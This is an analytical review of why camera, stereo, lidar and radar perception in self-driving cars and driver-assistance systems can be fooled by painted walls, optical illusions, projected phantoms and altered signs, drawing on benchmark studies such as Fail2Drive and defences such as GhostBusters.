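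For *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025), Yao, Liu and colleagues photographed pictures, painted surfaces and screens with a stereo camera, and measured the true distances with a lidar-based depth camera. They then checked each network's estimates of disparity, the shift in a point's position between the left and right images, which is used to calculate depth. Networks that used a single image were wrong by more than five pixels of disparity on 25 to 82 per cent of the image, and the best of them reached 25 per cent only after its estimates were corrected using the true depths. Stereo networks were wrong by that much on 3 to 7 per cent.

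According to that paper's abstract, illusions also fool stereo methods, but in its results stereo mostly held up on pictures and failed on glass and mirrors. The task was probably easier than it would be on a road. Yao and colleagues describe fine-tuning models on illusion images before testing, which may have helped the stereo networks. The scenes were also small, mostly table tops and indoor walls, where disparities are much larger than at 30 or 60 metres.

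Yao and colleagues also tested two networks, Dust3R and VGGT, that combine several views of a scene. Both failed on about 37 per cent of pixels, much closer to the single-image networks than to the stereo ones. The researchers attribute this to a strong bias towards single-image cues. A network may therefore not use the evidence that a picture is flat, even when it has that evidence.

The surroundings of a picture also affect how a model estimates its depth, according to Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) in *The 3D Mirage*. They collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and advertisements that look three-dimensional, and cropped each one in four ways to remove some of the surroundings. All six depth models they examined produced false structure on flat surfaces. In one driving scene, a model correctly estimated that the road was flat from the whole image, but produced nonexistent obstacles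 from the cropped road alone.

One study scored the models by how sharply the estimated depth bends across a region that is actually flat. In one comparison, the score was about 861 for an illusion and about 54 for an edited version without the illusion. This measure could largely miss a painted wall, because a road is also flat, so mistaking the wall for a road gives the wrong tilt but little bending.

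As a car approaches a wall, the picture also crowds the real surroundings out of the camera's view, but only late in the approach. At 30 metres, a wall 8 metres wide spans only about 270 pixels, so a wide-angle image still shows plenty of real scenery around it. Loss of context therefore probably doesn't explain why a car would miss the wall at the distance where it should brake.

A network may even contain the right answer without using it. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, tested eleven models that answer questions about images. They asked which of two objects was closer, and made scenes in which the farther one was lower in the frame or looked larger. When height in the frame was misleading, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 42.8 per cent of the time and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B 7.4 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

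Zou and Marttinen then trained a simple classifier on Qwen's internal representations of the two objects, and it identified the closer object in 99 per cent of the same scenes. When they strengthened that signal, Qwen's accuracy rose from 42.8 to 71.4 per cent. The gain was smaller in real photographs, from 75.0 to 80.6 per cent, and for one model, Gemma-4-31B, the same treatment made the answers worse. In the real photographs they sampled, the lower of two clearly separated objects was the closer one 76 per cent of the time, so a model that judges the lower object to be closer will usually be right.

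The experiment used still images and general-purpose models, so it is not direct evidence about cars. A single frame of a well-made painted wall might also contain no correct depth signal to strengthen. But the experiment does show that a network can give a wrong output even when it contains the evidence for the right one, which matters when people argue over whether a car's cameras or its software missed the wall.

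Comparing frames can introduce new errors. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a pattern for the side of a car. The pattern is fixed, but its appearance changes as another car drives past. When they added it by computer to recorded driving scenes, research detectors placed the patterned car a little farther from its true position in each successive frame, so it seemed to be cutting in. A check for consistency over time would not have caught these errors, because they were consistent. However, Ju and colleagues optimised the pattern against particular detectors, which the maker of an ordinary painted wall does not do.

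### Repeated stripes and stereo errors

Stereo is the camera method best suited to exposing a painted wall, but it depends on matching each point in one image to the same point in the other, which repeated patterns make difficult. Suppose a striped fence is 30 metres away, the cameras are 30 centimetres apart, and the fence shifts by 10 pixels between the two images. If the stripes repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 5 and 15 pixels match equally well, so the software may place the fence at 60 or 20 metres instead.

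The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) reported that this weakness affects both conventional stereo algorithms and AI models. Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team used simulations and a real vehicle at the university's test facility, and will present the study at a computer security conference in November.

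The announcement does not give the size of the errors, and its claim that a small, well-placed pattern is enough fits poorly with earlier work. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a small patch with a plainly repeated pattern barely affected the result, giving an estimate of 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7, and an effective patch needed a more elaborate structure. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) also found printed patterns that disturb both learned and conventional matching, but those patterns came from a search for effective ones. The most likely explanation is that the design and position of the pattern matter, and that most striped objects do less harm than a carefully chosen one.

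Rampazzi says such errors "can also happen naturally", for example with the stripes of a fence. That is plausible, but the announcement does not cover how often they happen on real roads. Misleading patterns can occur without an attacker in other tasks too. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, found that shadows in simulated scenes reduced the accuracy of lane detectors by up to 7.2 per cent.

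To address this, her team changed the matching process. For conventional algorithms, they added software that recognises repeated patterns and prevents the system from choosing a wrong match. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns, instead of only training them on more examples.

### Occupancy prediction

Occupancy prediction finds free space without recognising objects. It divides the space around the car into small boxes and estimates the probability that something fills each one. To do this, a network typically extracts features from every camera image and assigns them to the boxes along each line of sight. It may also add features from earlier frames, after correcting for the car's movement. The planner then avoids boxes that are probably full. With boxes 40 centimetres on each side, a wall 8 metres wide and 2.4 metres high fills 120 of them.

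Predicting which boxes of space are full helps with objects the network has no category for, such as a fridge on the road. It helps less with a painted wall, because the network still has to infer from the images which boxes are full. If it relies on perspective and height in the frame, it will mark the boxes at the wall as empty and place a road surface behind them. If it makes good use of earlier frames, it can detect that all the painted marks are approaching together. The training examples probably affect which of these happens, and ordinary driving includes very few upright surfaces that look like the road ahead.

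Tesla described its own occupancy network at AI Day in 2022. According to the company, the network uses video from the car's eight cameras to estimate which volumes of space are filled and how they are moving, without recognising the object. Tesla has since described FSD from version 12 onwards as an end-to-end system. It has not published enough for outsiders to tell what part occupancy prediction plays in that system, or whether the Autopilot software in Mark Rober's car used it.

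Any account of why a particular Tesla hit the wall or stopped is an inference. Kyle Paul's older Model Y registered the wall only when the car was almost touching it. This could happen if the system relied on cues from single frames, or if it detected the wall earlier but gave it too low a probability to act on or display.

The newer car's success also has several possible explanations. If its cameras put twice as many pixels across the same view, the 3.5-pixel gap at 40 metres would become 7 pixels, which is easier to measure. Newer software might have made better use of earlier frames, or training might have included more walls. The car might also have detected the wall from an edge, a seam or a difference in brightness rather than from motion.

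A tester could narrow the possibilities by driving the older car at the same wall, in the same light, with the picture replaced by plain grey. If the car stopped, the picture probably caused the earlier failures. If it did not, the software probably has trouble with walls in general.

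## What lidar and radar add, and why a car can still hit the wall

Lidar measures distance, whereas with a camera it has to be estimated from images, so a car with lidar should stop at a painted wall. The prototype Lexus in Mark Rober's video did. But *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) put walls in front of simulated cars, and a research model with lidar failed every time, even when the wall had no road printed on it.

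### What a laser pulse measures

If a lidar's pulse takes a time *t* to reach an object and return (0.2 microseconds for a wall 30 metres away), the object's distance is

*d* = *ct*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light. Ink affects how much light comes back but not when it arrives, so a photograph of a road gives the same distance as bare plaster.

Even one lidar beam can show that the road does not continue. Suppose the lidar is 1.8 metres above a flat road and one beam points two degrees downwards. The beam would normally reach the asphalt 52 metres away. If a wall stands 30 metres away, the pulse returns from the wall instead, and the software can calculate that it hit something about 75 centimetres above the ground. At that distance, a unit with beams 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically would put roughly 900 points on a wall 8 metres wide and 2.4 metres high,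 which is enough to show that the lane is blocked.

### Fog, spray and dark surfaces

Lidar fails when too little of the pulse returns. Fog weakens the pulse on the way out and on the way back. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, models this by multiplying the returning power by exp(−2*αR*), where *R* is the distance to the target and *α* depends on the density of the fog. By that formula, a target 30 metres away returns about 3 per cent of the power it would in clear air when fog limits visibility to 50 metres, and about a third when visibility is 165 metres.

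Fog droplets also reflect some light. If their reflection is stronger than the obstacle's, the lidar reports a point in the fog, closer than the obstacle. Fog can therefore hide a real obstacle and create a false one in the same measurement.

Water spray has a similar effect. *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) reports that the front of a car returned 757 points in clear air but only 282 to 325 through sprayed mist. That may still be plenty for detecting a nearby car, but a distant child-sized dummy returns far fewer points to begin with, so losing more than half of them matters more.

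Some surfaces are hard for lidar to measure even in dry, clear air. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists dark materials that reflect too little laser light and wet asphalt, where the water layer absorbs the pulse and leaves gaps in the measured ground. Clear glass lets most of the pulse through, so the lidar may measure whatever is behind it.

None of this would hide an ordinary printed wall in good weather. Very dark ink might leave a few holes in the point cloud, but the rest of the wall would still return light. Software also should not treat a missing return as proof of empty space.

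### Why radar software discounts a wall

Radar can also measure the distance to a wall whatever picture is on it. But it is hard to decide which radar returns matter, because a wall approaches a moving car at about the same speed as bridges, road signs, parked cars and everything else that is stationary.

According to *SAFERad* (2025), most automotive radars can distinguish speeds about 0.25 metres per second apart. That is enough to tell a moving car from a fixed object, but not a wall from an overhead bridge. At 70 mph, a bridge three degrees above the car's line of travel approaches only 0.04 metres per second more slowly than a wall straight ahead.

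Height would distinguish a wall from a bridge, but many automotive radars measure it poorly. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) explains that the radars' narrow vertical field of view makes it hard to tell whether a car could drive underneath an object. At 70 mph, a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 86 metres to stop. At that distance, the underside of a bridge 5 metres high is only about three degrees above the radar.

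These confusions occur on real roads. The same paper cites test data from comma.ai, a driver assistance company, in which overhead structures triggered two of ten automatic emergency braking events. Radar also produces ghost detections, which show an object at a position where there is none. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (Kopp, Kellner and colleagues, 2021) attributes many of them to radio waves that bounce off guardrails or concrete walls before returning.

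Many driver assistance systems therefore give little weight to radar returns from stationary objects unless a camera confirms them. This reduces false alarms but makes missed obstacles more likely. This rule may have contributed to the Tesla crashes into stationary emergency vehicles that NHTSA investigated, since Teslas built before 2021 carried radar. A painted wall is a particularly bad case for the rule because the picture misleads the camera that has to confirm the radar return.

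Whether radar detects a wall also depends on the wall's material. Rober's was made of styrofoam, which reflects very little radio energy. *SAFERad* describes filters that keep only the strongest radar returns, and such a filter might remove a foam wall. Concrete reflects much more, so a radar's failure to detect a foam wall would be weak evidence that it would miss a concrete one.

### Cameras alone or several sensors

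Tesla is the best-known advocate of relying on cameras alone. Elon Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019, and in 2021 the company began building cars without radar. Tesla argues that people drive mainly by sight, and that road signs, signals and lane markings are designed for human eyes. Cameras are also cheap enough to fit to every car, which gives Tesla a huge supply of video for training.

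Musk has also argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe. In August 2025 he wrote on X that when lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras, the software has to choose which to act on. Radar's trouble with bridges supports part of this argument, because a car that always acted on its radar would sometimes brake when the road was clear.

The version of Waymo's driverless taxi announced in 2024 has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. The company argues that the three types of sensor have different weaknesses, so one can detect an obstacle that another misses.

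Tesla and Waymo each have a commercial interest in their position on lidar. Tesla has sold millions of cars without it, and Waymo can spread the cost of its sensors over many paid rides.

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their errors are independent. A car that brakes when either sensor detects something misses one obstacle in a million, but it also brakes for both sensors' false alarms. A car that brakes only when both sensors agree has far fewer false alarms, but it misses about two obstacles in 1,000, twice as many as with the camera alone.

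Musk is therefore right that adding a sensor can reduce safety, but whether it does depends on how the software combines the signals. The software could, for example, trust lidar over the camera about distance in clear air and trust it less in heavy fog. At a painted wall the choice is easy, because lidar has measured the distance and the camera has only estimated it. Waymo's argument is weaker where the errors are not independent. Thick fog affects cameras and lidar together, so the real benefit is smaller than the one-in-a-million figure implies.

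The painted-wall tests do not settle the dispute. Kyle Paul's newer Teslas stopped at the wall using only cameras, so a car does not always need lidar to stop there. The simulated results are evidence that lidar is not always enough.

### The Fail2Drive benchmark

Research models usually learn from examples how to turn combined camera and lidar signals into a path and speed, without a written rule for choosing between the two sensors. Such a model may receive correct lidar distances and still not brake if it didn't learn to use them during training.

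Fail2Drive, from the University of Tübingen, tests how well such models cope with new situations. It is a closed-loop test in the CARLA driving simulator, so the model's steering and braking change what it encounters next. Its 200 routes average 219 metres and form 100 matched pairs. In each pair, one route is familiar from standard CARLA driving, and the other has the same location and traffic but adds something new, such as an animal crossing the road or a car parked at an odd angle. There are 17 types of new scene.

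Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models. Five used only cameras, including SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model, and HiP-AD, which uses six cameras. TransFuser++ combined a camera with lidar. PlanT 2.0 used no sensors because the simulator gave it the true positions of objects. All seven were research models, not software from cars on sale.

On average, the success rate was about 15 percentage points lower on the new routes than on the familiar ones, a relative drop of 22.8 per cent. SimLingo's rate fell from 79.3 to 55.0 per cent and TransFuser++'s from 78.5 to 61.1 per cent. The researchers also tested a rule-based program that had access to the simulator's true data and that they had extended to handle the new scenes. Its success rate fell only from 97.0 to 95.3 per cent, so nearly all the routes could be completed.

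The drop varied with what the scene required. For the four strongest learned models, the combined score fell by an average of 53.6 per cent when they needed unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road or following pedestrians walking in the lane. It fell by 33.6 per cent when they had to steer around something unfamiliar, but by only 7.2 per cent when they had to slow down or stop for it.

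The models did best when the right response was to drive on. In one such scene, the researchers put a picture of a child or a red traffic light on an advertisement or bus stop. They grouped the results with those for other distractions, such as roadworks beside the road and crowds on the pavement. Across the group, TransFuser++ lost 2.2 per cent of its score and SimLingo 5.9 per cent, while HiP-AD gained 4.1 per cent. The pictures evidently did not cause widespread false alarms, though the grouped scores could hide a few. Real cars have sometimes braked for projected images, so this result may depend on the models or on how the pictures were displayed.

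### Why every model failed at the wall

In the Wall scene, a wall blocks the whole road for 60 seconds and then disappears, so the model has to stop, wait and drive on. Four of the five walls carry a photograph of a road, and the fifth is plain brick. The four strongest models all scored about 100 on the paired routes but 0 in the Wall scene.

That score is the harmonic mean of the driving score *D* and the success rate *S*, or 2*DS*/(*D* + *S*). It is zero whenever no run succeeds, even if the car completed much of the route. A zero means that every run failed, but the runs may have failed in different ways.

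SimLingo failed in at least two ways. At a wall with a road photograph, it planned a path along the printed road and identified a vehicle in the picture. At another wall, apparently the brick one, it responded to the obstacle by trying to change lanes, but hit it. The picture seems to have affected only how SimLingo failed.

The scores do not establish that deceptive appearance caused the failure in the Wall test, although Gerstenecker and colleagues present it that way. The paired route is an empty road, so the wall adds an unfamiliar object and a need to wait as well as a picture. No run succeeded at the brick wall, which has no picture of a road on it. PlanT 2.0 also scored zero, although it receives no images and a photograph could not have deceived it.

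Two other scenes help to separate the possible causes.

| Scene | Must the car wait? | Is the obstacle unfamiliar? | Does it show a road? | TransFuser++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullyBlocked | Yes | Partly | No | Score fell by 26.7% |
| CustomObstacles | No | Yes | No | Scored 22.8 |
| Wall, brick | Yes | Yes | No | No success |
| Wall, road photograph | Yes | Yes | Yes | No success |

In FullyBlocked, trucks, vans or hay bales close the road for 60 seconds. The models had trained only with obstacles they could drive around, so waiting was new to them here too. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5 per cent of its score even though it had the objects' exact positions, while TransFuser++ lost only 26.7 per cent. If TransFuser++ scored close to 100 on the paired empty roads, it must have succeeded in more than half of the blocked runs, so a lack of practice at waiting cannot fully explain why it never succeeded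 at a wall.

In one of its failures in FullyBlocked, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed, so better sensors would not have prevented the crash.

CustomObstacles puts unfamiliar objects in the lane, and the model has to steer around them. TransFuser++ scored 22.8, and the other three models scored between 11 and 12. In one example, the lidar data clearly showed the object, but TransFuser++'s detector did not mark it.

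Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models respond to familiar CARLA objects rather than to the presence of something solid in the lane. In their roadworks scenes, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33.2 to 0 when they removed the main warning sign, although the rest of the obstacle was still there. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the traffic cones and left the large sign.

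TransFuser++ probably failed at the wall for a similar reason. Its lidar probably measured the wall correctly, but nothing in its training had taught it to stop for a flat surface across the road. The photograph may have made the error worse, but the scores cannot show by how much, because the model already failed at plain brick. A better test would first train the model to stop at plain walls and then add the photograph. If it stopped at brick but drove into the photograph, the photograph would be the likely cause.

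### The same model at a gap between parked cars

*Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) tested the version of TransFuser++ that comes with Fail2Drive on a different obstacle, a gap between two parked cars in simulation. The gap narrowed over 12 steps from 3.64 metres to nothing, and each model drove at each width three times. The paper classed the four narrowest gaps, from 0 to 2.07 metres, as blocked because the car needed 2.30 metres to pass with room for its mirrors and a safety margin.

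TransFuser++ stopped in all 12 runs at the blocked widths, while SimLingo made contact in all 12. TransFuser++ never succeeded at a wall, so its ability to stop for ordinary cars fits the explanation that it had learned to respond to particular objects. However, it only had to stop at the parked cars, whereas in Fail2Drive it also had to wait and then finish the route.

In this scene, a model's sensors were a poor guide to whether it would stop. BridgeDrive, which has lidar like TransFuser++, never stopped at a blocked gap and made contact in all 12 runs. HiP-AD has only cameras and stopped in 11. These results count against lidar as the explanation for the difference between TransFuser++ and SimLingo.

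TransFuser++ did respond to an unusual object in another scene, where a vending machine stuck out into the lane but left enough room to pass. It did not attempt to pass in 25 of 36 runs, passed cleanly in eight and touched the machine in three. Three other learned models, including BridgeDrive and SimLingo, hit the machine every time. TransFuser++'s response to an unfamiliar object evidently depends on what the object is and where it is, so a single scene is not enough to predict it.

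### Why the driving score can reward pushing through

The usual driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. In Bench2Drive, whose scoring method Fail2Drive follows, hitting a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.60 and hitting a pedestrian by 0.50, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026).

The score can be higher for a collision than for the correct decision to stop. If a blocked gap is 39 per cent of the way along a route, a car that stops there and waits has no infractions and scores 39. A car that scrapes past one parked vehicle and finishes scores 60.

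Bulat and colleagues found that pushing through sometimes scored better than stopping. At the blocked widths, SimLingo pushed through and averaged 52.2, while the models that always stopped averaged about 40. BridgeDrive also pushed through but averaged only 36.1. Under those penalty factors, a car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 36, which may explain BridgeDrive's result.

The proposed measure, decision accuracy, averages how often the model passes cleanly when there is room and how often it stops when there is not. A model that always stops scores 0.5, as does one that never stops but passes every open gap cleanly.

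Across the parked cars and two scenes that required a left turn through oncoming traffic, BridgeDrive had a driving score of 71.8 and a decision accuracy of 0.26. TransFuser++ had a lower driving score, 59.5, but a higher decision accuracy, 0.49, which is still no better than always stopping. It was good at stopping for the parked cars, but it never waited when the gap in oncoming traffic was too short.

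Fail2Drive's success rate avoids part of this problem because a run with a collision does not count as a success, which is why the harmonic mean fell to zero at the wall. But a car that stops safely and never restarts counts as a failure, just like one that crashes at full speed. The speed at impact and the distance at which the car began to brake would be more useful than either score for judging whether it detected the wall.

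### Newer models and a separate obstacle check

More recent models do better on Fail2Drive. On the new scenes, *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports success rates of 75.0 per cent for BridgeDrive and 70.7 per cent for TFv6, which succeeds TransFuser++ and uses a camera, lidar and radar. A newer camera-only model, BevAD, reached 68.7 per cent, higher than the original result for TransFuser++ with lidar. Better training and software can evidently matter as much as an extra sensor.

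*AutoAgent0* also describes a more direct way to use lidar. It leaves the driving model unchanged but adds a separate obstacle detector and a set of rules that check each planned path before the car follows it. An optional component checks for disagreements between the sensors, such as a cluster of lidar points above the ground where the detector has found no object. One would expect this disagreement at a painted wall.

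In one simulated run at a wall with a photograph of a road on it, the driving model crashed when used alone. With the added system, the car stopped, waited until the wall disappeared and drove on. The task was therefore possible despite the photograph, but we can't tell which part of the system made the difference, because this is only one example and the researchers had trained the new detector to find static obstacles.

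The system also consults a vision-language model when it rejects all of the driving model's plans. The simulation pauses during these requests. In a separate timing test, requests to the default model typically took 4.7 seconds, during which a car travelling at 40 mph would cover 84 metres. The simple path checks do not have to wait for the language model, but the overall scores do not show how well the system would handle an emergency on a real road.

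Comparing sensors does not help if both are wrong. Security researchers have designed physical objects intended to defeat camera and lidar at the same time, so combining the two is not a complete defence against a deliberate attack. An ordinary painted wall does not defeat both. Evidence from whole vehicles is also limited. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues filtered 9,748 search results by venue and relevance, and based their review on 21 papers about attacks on complete driving systems.

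### From the simulator to real cars

Fail2Drive tested research models in a simulator, so its results do not show how a Waymo taxi or a Tesla would respond to the same wall. Some press coverage treated it as a test of actual driverless cars. Prada (2026), in *Why Researchers Are Making Self-Driving Cars Run Over Elephants*, wrote that it "puts driverless cars in weird, sometimes absurd situations" and linked the results to real-world failures.

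Gerstenecker and colleagues are more careful, describing CARLA as only pseudo-realistic and limiting their claims to simulation. They also argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. That is reasonable for a model trained in CARLA, which should at least cope with new objects in that simulator. It is less convincing for software trained on real roads, which might fail in CARLA because the simulated images and lidar data differ from its training data.

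Bulat and colleagues likewise say that their results do not show whether real vehicles would have the same limits. They also found that CARLA can give different results with the same settings. When they repeated one run five times, they got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The 12 stops out of 12 are strong evidence of how TransFuser++ behaves at those parked cars, but the smaller differences between models could be due to chance.

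## Projected and printed objects that make a car brake

The research models in Fail2Drive mostly drove past a picture of a child, but a real car had already braked for a picture of a pedestrian. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, showed projected and displayed images to two driver assistance products and recorded what each one did. (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems.)

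One product was the Tesla Model X, with Hardware 2.5 in some experiments and Hardware 3 in others. The other was the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera unit that warns the driver about hazards and speed limits but does not brake. Both ran software from 2020 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about cars on sale now, though they help explain how this kind of false alarm arises.

### A projected pedestrian

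Nassi and colleagues closed a road, projected a human figure onto it and drove the Model X with Hardware 2.5 towards the figure at 18 mph on Autopilot. The car's screen displayed a pedestrian, and the car braked to 14 mph. Their project page also shows a projected car that the Tesla treated as real.

The braking was a false alarm, but the Tesla slowed by only 4 mph. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared loses that much speed in about a quarter of a second and can stop from 18 mph in less than 5 metres. Either the Tesla braked gently or the team read the speed early in the manoeuvre. A run at a solid dummy in the same place would help to interpret the figure. On its own, the figure shows that the car reacted to the picture, but not that it reacted as strongly as it would to a person.

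### How long an image has to last

Human drivers can easily notice a projection that stays on the road, so the team also measured how long an image had to appear for the car to detect it. They put a white screen 2 metres in front of the Model X and projected 24 videos onto it at 24 frames a second. A stop sign appeared for one frame (about 41 milliseconds) of every second in the first video, two in the next, and so on up to all 24 in the last.

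The Tesla detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames. If each video played once, such signs appeared 105 times, so the result is well supported for a stationary car with a screen directly in front of it. A moving car may need longer to detect a smaller, more distant sign.

The Mobileye unit needed only about 125 milliseconds at 60 km/h, according to Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) repeats both thresholds from an article in Wired. At 60 km/h a car travels about 2 metres in 125 milliseconds and 7 metres in 416. Kaspersky explains that such thresholds are meant to reduce false alarms from things like dirt on a lens. A longer threshold would filter out more of these errors but also delay the response to a real sign, much as Uber's one-second pause delayed braking in Tempe.

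In the best-known demonstration, described in *Demo* (2021), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues inserted a stop sign into a McDonald's commercial for half a second. They played the commercial on a 42-inch television in the middle of a closed campus road, in place of a digital billboard. A Model X with Hardware 3 approached on Autopilot, detected the stop sign and stopped in the road. In a similar test, the Mobileye unit notified the driver of a false speed limit.

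The project page's summary gives the duration of the sign that stopped the Tesla as 125 milliseconds, not 500. That is far too short for the Tesla to detect reliably, so the summary probably uses the Mobileye figure by mistake.

The television also complicates the result because it is itself an obstacle in the middle of the road, and a car should stop for it. The stop sign on the Tesla's display supports the team's explanation, but the natural control would be to play the original commercial on the same screen. A real billboard would also be beside the road, farther from the car's path.

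### Why a car brakes for something without depth

The Model X had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras, but only the cameras could have detected a projected person. Nassi and colleagues believe the car probably followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, acting on what the camera detected even though no other sensor confirmed it. *Demo* states more firmly that the car resolves a disagreement between camera and depth sensors by treating the phantom as real.

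The experiments do not show that the software registered a disagreement between the camera and the other sensors. Ultrasonic sensors measure only short distances, and many systems give little weight to radar returns from stationary objects. If the Tesla's radar would have contributed little about a real person standing still, the lack of a return was weak evidence against the camera. Radar is even less useful for checking a stop sign, because it cannot read the sign and a real one is nearly as flat as a picture. The team could observe the display and the brakes but not the software's calculations, so they could not tell whether the car's response reflected a deliberate policy or a lack of useful radar evidence.

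Braking on the camera's evidence alone may still be the right choice. Hitting a person is so much worse than stopping needlessly that a car should brake even when a real person is unlikely to be there. When the camera clearly shows a human figure in the road, it is normally likely to be a real person, because people stand in roads far more often than anyone projects images of them there.

The team also attributes the problem to how object detectors are trained. The training images show real things and include no projections labelled as fake, so a detector learns to match outlines, edges and colours, which a projection also has. In one of the team's examples, a research detector labelled photographs of people in an advertisement as pedestrians. Nassi and colleagues therefore argue that phantoms are not ordinary software bugs that a programmer can fix by adding one condition.

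The researchers say they kept Tesla and Mobileye informed through emails sent between early May and October. They do not mention a reply from either company.

### A filter made of four networks

The team also built a countermeasure, GhostBusters, which uses only camera images to check whether a road sign is real. After the car's usual detector finds a sign, GhostBusters cuts the sign and its surroundings out of the image and gives a different version of the cut-out to each of four small neural networks.

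| Network | What it receives | What suggests a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The surroundings, with the sign blanked out | A place where signs do not normally stand |
| Surface | The sign in full colour | Bricks or leaves showing through |
| Light | The brightness of each pixel | More light than a real sign reflects |
| Depth | How each part of the image moved between frames | Sign and background moving together, as on one flat surface |

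A final network labels the sign real or fake by combining the internal signals of these four rather than counting their votes. The check takes about 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card.

Dividing the work this way keeps the filter from relying on a single clue. The team expected one large network to learn mainly that phantoms are bright, and then to fail on phantoms that weren't. They also tested the filter against eight attacks designed with full knowledge of it, and the four parts together remained much more accurate than any one alone.

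To train and test GhostBusters, Nassi and colleagues recorded real signs while driving through a city at night, then recorded signs they had projected onto nine surfaces. They report a true-positive rate of 0.994 at a false-positive rate of zero. A single network trained for the same task reached 0.976.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing which class counts as positive. If phantoms are the positive class, the filter caught 994 of every 1,000 phantoms and rejected no real signs. If real signs are the positive class, it accepted no phantoms but rejected 6 of every 1,000 real signs, which would be much worse on a road where nearly every sign is real.

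The first reading is more likely. The team write that the false-positive rate has to be very low because a car detects millions of objects, and this makes sense only if a false positive means rejecting a real object. Their usage is not entirely consistent, though, because in describing the context network they use "positive" for places where a sign belongs.

The filter's true false-positive rate may also be above zero. The test set contained 5,108 images of real and projected signs. Even if all the images had shown real signs, a filter that wrongly rejects 1 real sign in 1,700 would have about a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes. The team also tuned the filter's threshold to produce zero false positives, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new images.

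GhostBusters checks only road signs, so it would not have prevented the Tesla from braking for the projected pedestrian. A version for people would need new training images, but its depth network might have an easier task because a real person stands out from the background as the car moves, while a real sign is flat.

### The cost of rejecting a real person

Suppose a car with such a filter for people meets 100,000 real people for each phantom. If the filter catches every phantom but mistakenly rejects 1 real person in 1,000, it rejects 100 real people for each phantom it catches. More generally, if the car meets *N* real people per phantom, and the filter rejects a fraction *r* of the real people and catches a fraction *c* of the phantoms, it rejects *Nr*/*c* real people for each phantom it catches.

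If hitting a person is about 100 times as bad as braking for nothing, and every person the filter rejects is hit, the filter does more good than harm only when 100*Nr* is less than *c*. With 100,000 real people per phantom, *r* has to be below about one in ten million. To demonstrate an error rate that low, testers would need the filter to classify roughly 30 million independent images of real people without a mistake.

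The calculation overstates the danger in one respect, because the car will not always hit a person the filter rejects. The filter may accept the person in the next frame, or the driver may brake. But errors in successive frames are related, since a person in an unusual costume looks unusual in all of them.

The ratio of 100,000 to 1 is also only an assumption. It would be lower if phantoms included photographs of people on buses and shop fronts, which are much more common than projections. At 1,000 to 1, the same filter would discard one real person for each phantom it stopped.

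A carmaker could reduce the danger by limiting what the filter can do. For example, the car could slow down gently for a suspected phantom instead of ignoring it. If the car has lidar, the carmaker could let it ignore a suspected phantom only when the lidar, in clear air, has also found nothing solid there.

### Altered signs on commercial cars

Printed objects can also fool a car's sign reader. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently misled the sign reader of one commercial car in real driving. The researchers believed this was the first success of its kind. In *bAdvertisement* (2022), a Mobileye 630 PRO fitted to a real car accepted a road sign inside a printed advertisement as genuine. The researchers found that the unit ignored a sign's colour and surroundings.

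Cars sometimes misread objects even when no one is trying to fool them. *bAdvertisement* includes pictures of a Tesla mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign and the moon for a yellow traffic light.

Light can change how a camera records a sign without changing how the sign looks to people. In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Guo, Wu and colleagues lit signs with a lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice. Many car cameras record an image line by line, so the flicker appears as coloured stripes. In an outdoor test, the stripes made a sign classifier give the same wrong answer in up to 94 per cent of frames. The test used a camera model that Baidu, a Chinese technology company, specifies for its Apollo self-driving platform, but it did not use a production car.

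Results on research equipment often do not carry over to cars on sale. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial car models from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They used published attacks designed to cause the opposite error, making the car miss a real stop sign or 25 mph sign. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

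The reproduced attacks succeeded 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7 per cent of the time on the original research models, similar to or better than the published rates, so poor copies of the attacks do not explain the difference. Some commercial sign readers failed every time, so the low average does not mean that every car is safe. The results are best read as evidence about particular cars and signs.

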